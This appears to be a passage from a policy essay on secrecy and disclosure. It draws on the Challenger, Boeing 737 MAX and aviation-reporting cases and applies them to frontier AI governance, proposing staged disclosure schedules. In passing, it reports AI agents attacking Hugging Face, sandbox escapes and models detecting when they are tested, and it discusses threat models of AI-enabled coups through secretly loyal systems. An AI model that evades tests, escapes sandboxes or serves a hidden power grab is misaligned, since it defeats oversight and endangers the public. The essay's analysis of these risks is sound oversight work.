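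The briefings also show that secrecy towards civilians was only part of the problem. In November 1960, Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the target planning. Kistiakowsky reported that the plan assigned far more weapons than necessary to many targets. Eisenhower was alarmed but still approved it within weeks. The officials who took over from him in January started with much less information.

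The Kennedy administration found that the US nuclear war plan gave the president very few choices. At full strength, it would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies, even if China had stayed out of the war. McNamara's staff pressed for a revised plan, which took effect in 1962. It separated attacks on military forces from attacks on cities and let a president spare particular countries. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, but he left Eisenhower's emergency orders to commanders in place.

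Historians disagree about how much safer this made anyone. The new options gave a president some control he had lacked, but even the smaller ones involved so many weapons that millions of civilians would probably have died. Officers still did the detailed planning, and a president who saw a short briefing every year or so could hardly check it. Kennedy's officials had gained the right to see the plan, but learning enough to rewrite it was harder.

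### The night before *Challenger*'s launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah told NASA not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose sections were sealed with rubber O-rings. The engineers feared that cold rubber would not seal the joints quickly enough. They recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast was for a night well below freezing.

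Thiokol's engineers made their case against launching in a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. During that discussion, one executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The managers then returned to the call and recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven.

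That June, a presidential commission led by William Rogers reported that the officials with final authority over the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected after their managers gave way. Marshall's managers had treated the question as settled at their level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

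A House committee that investigated later in 1986 disagreed with the Rogers Commission about the main cause, blaming years of poor technical decisions rather than poor communication. In August 1985, NASA headquarters had received a briefing on O-ring damage that the Commission itself considered detailed enough to require action before the next flight. On that evidence, senior managers lacked the crucial warning on 27 January, but they had known of a dangerous fault for five months and kept the shuttle flying.

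Nobody at the meeting the night before the Challenger launch had put together the available figures on temperature and O-ring damage. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been only about 1 in 300.

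Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who wrote about structural secrecy, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that nobody had needed to conceal anything. NASA and Thiokol had seen O-ring damage repeatedly, analysed it each time, and concluded that the joint was still acceptable. Each safe flight made further damage look more normal. On 27 January 1986, Marshall's managers asked for quantitative data, as they always did, but the engineers had mostly photographs and a suspicion. Once Thiokol changed its recommendation, the managers saw no rule requiring them to report the disagreement.

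Vaughan's explanation is persuasive about the years before the launch, since a cover-up would have needed so many participants. It fits the teleconference less well. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, argued that NASA had reversed its usual practice by making engineers prove that a flight was unsafe. The Rogers Commission also found that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate an important customer, and people can feel that kind of pressure even when they follow the rules.

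The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's record gave managers little reason for that confidence. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was nearly 100%. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate over the engineers' by a factor of about 1.3, far too little to justify a thousandfold difference. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

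### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically in those manoeuvres. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

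Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In 2013, Boeing employees wrote in meeting notes that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system.

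Boeing later changed MCAS so that it could act at low speeds and move the tail's control surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 in the original design. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group that set training requirements agreed, without knowing about the change.

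Forkner may not have known about it either. That November, after seeing MCAS behave unexpectedly in a simulator, he messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors accused him of withholding the change from the FAA after he learned of it. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing had admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that its employees had deceived the FAA's training group.

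In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published a report on the aircraft that accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and described several facts that had not left the company. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had found the result catastrophic. The committee also found cases in which Boeing employees who checked the aircraft's compliance on the FAA's behalf knew of concerns but did not report them.

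The FAA also failed to act on information it did have. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, because it expected alert pilots to manage until the fix was ready. The Ethiopian crash came 132 days after the Lion Air crash.

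Republicans on the committee did not join the report, and some put more weight on pilots' training and skill. Indonesian investigators found several causes besides MCAS, including a badly repaired sensor and mistakes by the airline and the crew. These factors help explain why the first aircraft crashed and others did not, but they do little to excuse Boeing's silence about MCAS, since pilots and airlines could have prepared better for a fault in the system if they had known it existed.

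Boeing's directors had set up few ways to hear about such faults. Shareholders sued them for failing in their duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty, and on 7 September 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss that claim. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and did not require managers to report on it. Boeing had safety review groups of engineers and managers, but none reported to the board.

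After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's directors relied on management's assurances that the 737 MAX was safe. They held their first call about the accident nearly four weeks later, and attendance was optional. The judge, Morgan Zurn, held that even if managers had sometimes mentioned safety, occasional reports made at their own discretion were not a system for informing the board.

At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the shareholders' factual claims are true, so Zurn did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, without admitting wrongdoing. A better reporting system might not have revealed the MCAS fault before the first crash, because managers may not have understood it. But after the crash, a director with a regular safety report and an engineer to question could have challenged the decision to keep the aircraft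 in service.

### A reporting system that pilots trusted

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

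In 1975, the FAA set up a national scheme for reporting safety problems and promised not to punish most people who used it. But pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power over pilots and employs experts who can understand their reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

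A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA a description of what happened. At least two analysts read it, and they can phone the pilot for details. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name, returns it to the pilot, and keeps no record of who sent the report. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and puts reports without identifying details into a public database. The promise of confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

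The returned slip can also protect the pilot from a penalty. If the FAA finds out about the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine a pilot who can show a slip for a report made within ten days, or suspend their licence. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another violation in the previous five years.

Confidentiality removes most of the risk in reporting a mistake that nobody else has noticed. If somebody may have noticed it already, immunity gives the pilot a reason to report it. A scheme that offered only confidentiality would therefore probably get fewer reports of mistakes that controllers can see on radar. Because the immunity excludes deliberate violations, the FAA gives up little of its ability to punish recklessness.

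NASA's reporting system for pilots cannot measure how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots stay silent, and NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything. In the months before the Ethiopian crash, several pilots reported problems with the 737 MAX, including a captain who complained in November 2018 that the aircraft's manual was inadequate. The system worked well and passed the information on, but grounding the aircraft was not NASA's decision. Some of the reported events probably had nothing to do with MCAS, and the FAA already knew about MCAS by then.

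### How far the comparison with AI holds

These four cases are not a representative sample. Historians study *Challenger* because it exploded, and nobody keeps a similar archive of launches that went well after managers overruled an engineer. The cases can show how information failed to reach decision-makers, but not how often secrecy or a missing report leads to disaster. Investigators also knew in hindsight which warning mattered, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 had to pick out the important warning from everything else their monitors flagged.

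Private ownership makes AI most like the Boeing case. The US government built the atomic bomb, so the people kept in ignorance were mainly in other parts of the same government, and Congress could in principle have refused to pay for it. An AI company can raise its own money from investors and customers. But no American official has to approve a frontier model before its developer uses it internally. The FAA had to certify the MAX before an airline could carry passengers in it, so officials who knew less than Boeing still had a point at which they could demand answers. NASA could likewise have refused to accept Thiokol's boosters.

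AI also changes faster. The O-ring joint had flown for nearly five years before *Challenger* with few important changes, so old evidence was still relevant. The two MAX crashes were 132 days apart, and at the recent pace of progress, the length of task that the best models can complete would roughly double in that time. A regulator that took that long to understand an incident might find that the company had already deactivated the model involved, as happened with the prototype from the Hugging Face attack. But organisational faults last longer, so a rule about who may stop a test is worth checking whichever model is being tested.

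NASA had only 24 flights to learn from, while an AI company can run the same test many thousands of times. If a model completed about 300,000 independent runs without a particular failure, testers could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate in those conditions was below 1 in 100,000. Developers already run tests on that scale. But the calculation fails if the runs are near copies of each other or if the model can detect that it is being tested, as models, unlike O-rings, sometimes can. A huge number of runs without a failure could then give executives the same false confidence that NASA's managers had.

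Even a perfect test needs an agreed definition of failure. NASA's engineers and managers gave estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle that differed by a factor of a thousand, but they agreed on what losing one meant, and events eventually showed whose estimate was closer. The FAA's analysts could likewise measure the harm they feared in crashes. AI developers have no equivalent unit. A sandbox escape, for example, may be a serious warning or the expected result of a test that could not be completed honestly. Two careful, honest executives could read the same count of incidents and disagree about whether the company was getting safer.

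A version of the aviation reporting system could help AI staff share mistakes, such as a badly isolated test or an alert that somebody closed too early, but it would have to offer them different protection. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away. AI researchers have no licence and mainly fear their employers, so immunity granted by a government agency would protect them only if a law also stopped the company from punishing them. Confidentiality would also be harder to keep. Thousands of pilots fly into a busy airport, but perhaps five people saw a particular training run go wrong, and their manager would recognise the report even without a name on it.

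## When is it better that fewer people know?

Restricting who knows one fact can help another to spread. NASA gets honest reports from pilots partly because it keeps their names secret, and the same principle applies to frontier AI. Almost nobody thinks a company should let strangers copy its model's weights, or that it should hide a coming attack from the victims. People disagree about who should know the facts between these extremes, such as test results, training methods and records of who received a warning.

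### Reasons to tell fewer people

A government that steals a released model stays months behind its developer. To catch up, it has to steal the newest internal model, as Acharya and Delaney argued in AI Frontiers. They listed several security lapses. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. RAND's security scale for AI developers has five levels, the highest meant to withstand the world's best attackers. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2.

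These cases are good reasons to guard weights, passwords and methods, but weaker reasons to hide a test score, since nobody can rebuild a model from its score. Even so, news that a method works can help a rival. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without showing the model's full reasoning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model four months later. DeepSeek might have developed one anyway, but by then it knew the approach was worth the money.

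Some findings help attackers before defenders can act. A security researcher who discovers a software flaw normally tells the maker first and publishes later. Google's Project Zero team, for example, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same principle when they told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public. This works if somebody can make a fix in time. A way of making a pathogen more dangerous may have no fix for years, so the case for keeping it secret indefinitely is much stronger.

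Fear of a panic is a narrower reason for secrecy. In September 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency help, and the next day customers queued to withdraw their savings. The withdrawals made the bank more likely to fail. With most AI findings, the public's reaction doesn't make the problem worse. If investors sell a developer's shares because its model has hacked a customer, the company may be worth less than they thought. The argument is stronger for a flaw in banking software, because frightened depositors could harm a bank by withdrawing their money before any hacker exploited the flaw.

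Staff may also write less candidly if outsiders might read their notes. Ilya Sutskever sent his 2023 memo about Sam Altman to three directors in a disappearing e-mail, and lawyers questioned him about it under oath within three years. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

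The US Federal Reserve offers an unusual test of the worry about candour. Until 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee didn't know that the Fed kept transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then began publishing the transcripts after a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, compared meetings before and after the change. It found that less experienced members conformed more but also came better prepared, and that the better preparation seemed to matter more. An AI engineer has more to fear than a central banker, because a sentence such as "this test isn't safe" could appear in a lawsuit the following year. Still, the result suggests that a long delay can preserve much of the candour in a meeting.

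### How quickly secrets leak

If each of N people independently has a chance p of leaking a secret in a year, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, the chance of a leak that year is about 40% with 50 people and about 99% with 500.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a model of this kind to estimate how long hypothetical conspiracies could last, with parameters taken from known scandals. Those scandals are a biased sample because nobody can count the people who kept secrets that never came out, so the true rate of leaks may be lower. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counts accidental releases as well as deliberate ones.

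The number of people who know a secret also tends to grow. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) amended his equations for groups that change in size. Suppose 20 people know about a project in its first year, 100 in its second and 500 in its third, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance that it has leaked is then 18% after one year, 70% after two and 99.8% after three.

It is crude to assume that people leak independently, because people in one company share managers, grievances and computer systems. A round of dismissals can make everybody more willing to talk, and one intruder can read the whole staff's messages. Suppose each person's chance of leaking is 0.1% in nine years out of ten and 9.1% in the tenth, when something goes badly wrong, so that the average is still 1%.

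| People who know | Chance of a leak in a year, if independent | Chance with the same average but occasional bad years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 14% |
| 500 | 99% | 45% |

A company with 500 informed employees may therefore keep a secret for several calm years, then have it leak during a single month of turmoil. The calm years don't show that the secret was safe.

Whether a leak does harm depends on what gets out and who receives it. A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. That worries a security officer guarding a model's weights, but it should reassure the public if the secret is that a company is covering up a danger.

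### Reasons to tell more people

Extra readers catch mistakes. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI had misunderstood why its agents attacked Hugging Face. The night before *Challenger* launched, figures were available that could have shown its managers the danger of cold weather. A few well-chosen readers may be enough, but to choose them the company has to know which expertise it lacks.

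Defenders need time as well as information. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by about four months on average, so an ability that one company discovers today may soon be available to anyone with enough computing power. If the company keeps quiet for three of those months, a hospital or software maker loses most of its time to prepare, and attackers can still get the ability.

There is also a moral argument that people should have a say in the risks others impose on them. Requiring everyone's consent to a training run, as doctors need a patient's consent to an operation, would let one objector stop any project. A more workable version is that voters' representatives should know enough to allow or forbid the risk. The United States applied a similar idea after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. A 1986 law made companies tell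 local communities which hazardous chemicals they stored.

### Power that nobody outside can see

Exclusive knowledge could also help a small group seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that would-be rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse to help or reveal the plan. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work. The paper describes three ways AI might enable a coup: leaders could deploy AI systems openly loyal to them, somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on, or a few people could have sole access to abilities such as advanced hacking and military planning.

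If a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, it will almost certainly come out within a year. If five people can carry it out with a large number of obedient AI agents, the chance of exposure that year falls to about 5%.

Stix and colleagues apply this argument to internal deployment. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a company's next model. They use it at first for ordinary company business and later for their own ends, relying on fewer human assistants and leaving less of a paper trail than a corrupt executive normally would.

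Outsiders might not notice the model's abilities growing either, because the improvement could come from better software instead of new data centres. Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms now improve enough each year to get the same performance from a third of the computing power. If an internal model raised that rate from threefold to ninefold a year, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months without buying more chips.

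One objection is that this is far from anything known to exist. A coup would still need control of police and soldiers, whom no known AI system can replace. The leads over rivals measured in 2026 were also mostly a few months, which is little time to overpower a state. Davidson and colleagues would answer that AI could lengthen such a lead by speeding up research, and that armed forces may come to rely on AI. Both are plausible, but neither is evidence of how likely a coup is.

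Spreading dangerous abilities gives more people the chance to misuse them, which is a good reason to limit who can run an unrestricted model but a poor reason to hide that it exists. If ten outsiders know what a model can do and who is using it, a secret plot is harder to carry out, even if none of them can use the model.

Telling the government may not be enough, because a president or general could be planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the possible culprits. If an AI company reports only to the president's staff, it reduces the danger from its own executives but may increase the danger from the president. Legislators and courts therefore need information that doesn't depend on the executive branch's goodwill.

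Stix and colleagues recommend that fewer employees have access as models become more capable. This makes misuse by ordinary staff less likely but leaves fewer witnesses to misuse by their superiors. To make up for this, they propose an oversight board that can review how people use the model, and "coup evaluations" that test whether a model would help to overthrow a government. The board would add little unless it were independent of the executives with the widest access.

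### Different facts for different recipients

Most arguments for restriction concern methods and attack details, while most arguments for openness concern dangers, safeguards and who is responsible for them. A disclosure scheme can therefore treat these two kinds of information differently.

Kolt and colleagues propose that only government bodies see information about how a developer trains and uses its models, such as the computing power, data and training techniques. Safety test results and information about incidents, near misses and safeguards would go to other developers and independent experts as well as to government. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own, so that none could benefit from others' disclosures without making any. Reports to other developers and the experts might omit the company's name, but government would normally receive it.

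The proposal by Kolt and colleagues protects trade secrets better than it protects the public from dangerous details. In its biology examples, competing developers and outside experts would receive the results of tests on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, while only the government would receive the list of biology papers in the training data. Some of the group worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, which has obvious reasons to care about trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues require the experts to have very good information security, and note that recipients could misuse what they learn. A safer version would send competing developers the result and the safeguard, but not the steps.

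Kolt and colleagues also say a government recipient needs security, technical skill, legal power to respond and independence. They think different agencies might receive different facts, with cyber results going to a cybersecurity agency. But their list of American recipients includes no congressional committee.

Stix and colleagues focus on models that a company uses internally. Staff with access would receive a system card before they started work, so that they understood what they were using. If the model affected national security, a government agency would get much more, including test results, safeguards, rules on who can use the model, and emergency plans. The public would learn only in general terms how the company governs internal use, because Stix and colleagues fear that more detail would encourage rivals to race. The public therefore wouldn't know whether anyone follows the rules.

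Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that companies publish whatever isn't sensitive, so that academics and campaigners can help analyse it, and send the rest to a federal agency. They think state governments generally can't process such reports securely, a criticism that applies to California's current arrangement. They estimate that the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one e-mail each every few months. This is a fair estimate of the work of sending the reports, but it leaves out the work of writing them.

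Winter and Bullock also want staff to be able to report a serious danger to a designated agency even when nobody has broken the law. American railway workers are already protected if they report a "hazardous safety or security condition". If an AI company put a finding in the wrong category, a similar channel would let an employee send it to officials without publishing it. Winter and Bullock would also let agencies share information with each other and with close allies.

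### One dangerous result

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, testers at an American developer find that an unreleased model can take over a pump controller used by thousands of water utilities in several countries. It succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts without human help. The company had planned to release it in July. A reasonable schedule might be:

| Recipient | When | What it receives | What it doesn't need |
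|---|---|---|---|
| Board's safety committee | Within 1 day | The success rate, who can use the model, what managers have stopped, and any disagreement among the testers | The attack code |
| The US Commerce Department's testing centre and the US cybersecurity agency | Within 1 day | Full results, records of the attempts and access to the model | Training methods |
| The controller's maker | Within 2 days | The flaw and the attack code | Other facts about the model |
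| Members of both parties on the responsible congressional committees | Within 7 days | A closed briefing on the danger and on what the company and agencies are doing | The flaw and the attack code |
| Allied cybersecurity agencies | Within 7 days | The name of the product and any temporary defences; access to the model for those with their own testers | Training methods |
| Water utilities | Within 14 days | Instructions for protecting the controller | How the attack works |
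| The public | Day 14, then day 90; at once if attacks begin | First a short notice, then a report with the success rate, dates and decisions | The attack code |

The early messages should include what the testers haven't confirmed, because early results can mislead. Astra's first success, for example, was against a browser that lacked some of its usual protections. A misleading result calls for a correction later, but the risk of one is a poor reason to leave directors uninformed while staff continue to use the model.

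If attackers can download a similar model after 120 days, utilities that get their instructions on day 14 have 106 days to act on them. If managers keep the result to themselves for 90 days first, the utilities have 16 days.

The attack code might reach 35 people at the developer, the agencies and the maker. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one does so within 90 days is about 8%. But if 5,000 utility workers receive the instructions, the chance of a leak within a week is about 62% at the same rate. The company should therefore assume that the instructions will get out and write them so that they don't help an attacker. It should also tell the public on the same day, or people will hear an incomplete version from someone else.

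Much of this schedule would depend on goodwill today. The test result wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under California's law, so state officials might first see it in a quarterly summary. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that releasing Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws, without any warning would probably have been legal but could have done a lot of harm.

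### Who decides what stays secret?

If the developer decides which facts are too dangerous to share, it can hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Government officials may do the same, since they also have failures to hide.

After a US Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The government said that releasing it would reveal military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report, although the judges could have read it to check the claim. One victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment. A federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because details of how the aircraft worked might have been sensitive when the government withheld the report.

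A 2009 executive order forbids American officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. The ban is sensible, but an official who breaks it is unlikely to admit the motive. An appeals panel of officials from several agencies strengthens the ban, and has released at least part of the disputed material in most cases it has decided.

The 1986 chemical law applies a similar check to companies. A company can withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret, but it must give the Environmental Protection Agency the name and its reasons. Anybody can challenge the trade secret claim, and the law set a $25,000 penalty for frivolous claims. AI developers could likewise file the full version of whatever they withhold, with a reason and an expiry date. An outside panel could hear challenges from legislators, evaluators and staff. METR's agreement with Anthropic already includes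 a small part of this, since METR can say publicly whether it agrees with a redaction.

A panel would make mistakes too. It could later release something it had wrongly withheld, but nobody could take back a dangerous method once it was released. That justifies caution about methods, but not treating every fact in a document as one. Developers and officials could also agree on the categories before a test, when neither side knows which choice will embarrass it.

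Attackers can often do little with the facts that most embarrass a developer, such as when staff first saw a problem, whom they told, and how long managers took to respond. A company should keep the description of a gap in its monitoring private until it has closed the gap, but it usually needn't withhold the dates. If the developer in the water example wanted to remove from its day-90 report the date its chief executive learned of the result, the panel could ask how that date would help an attacker.
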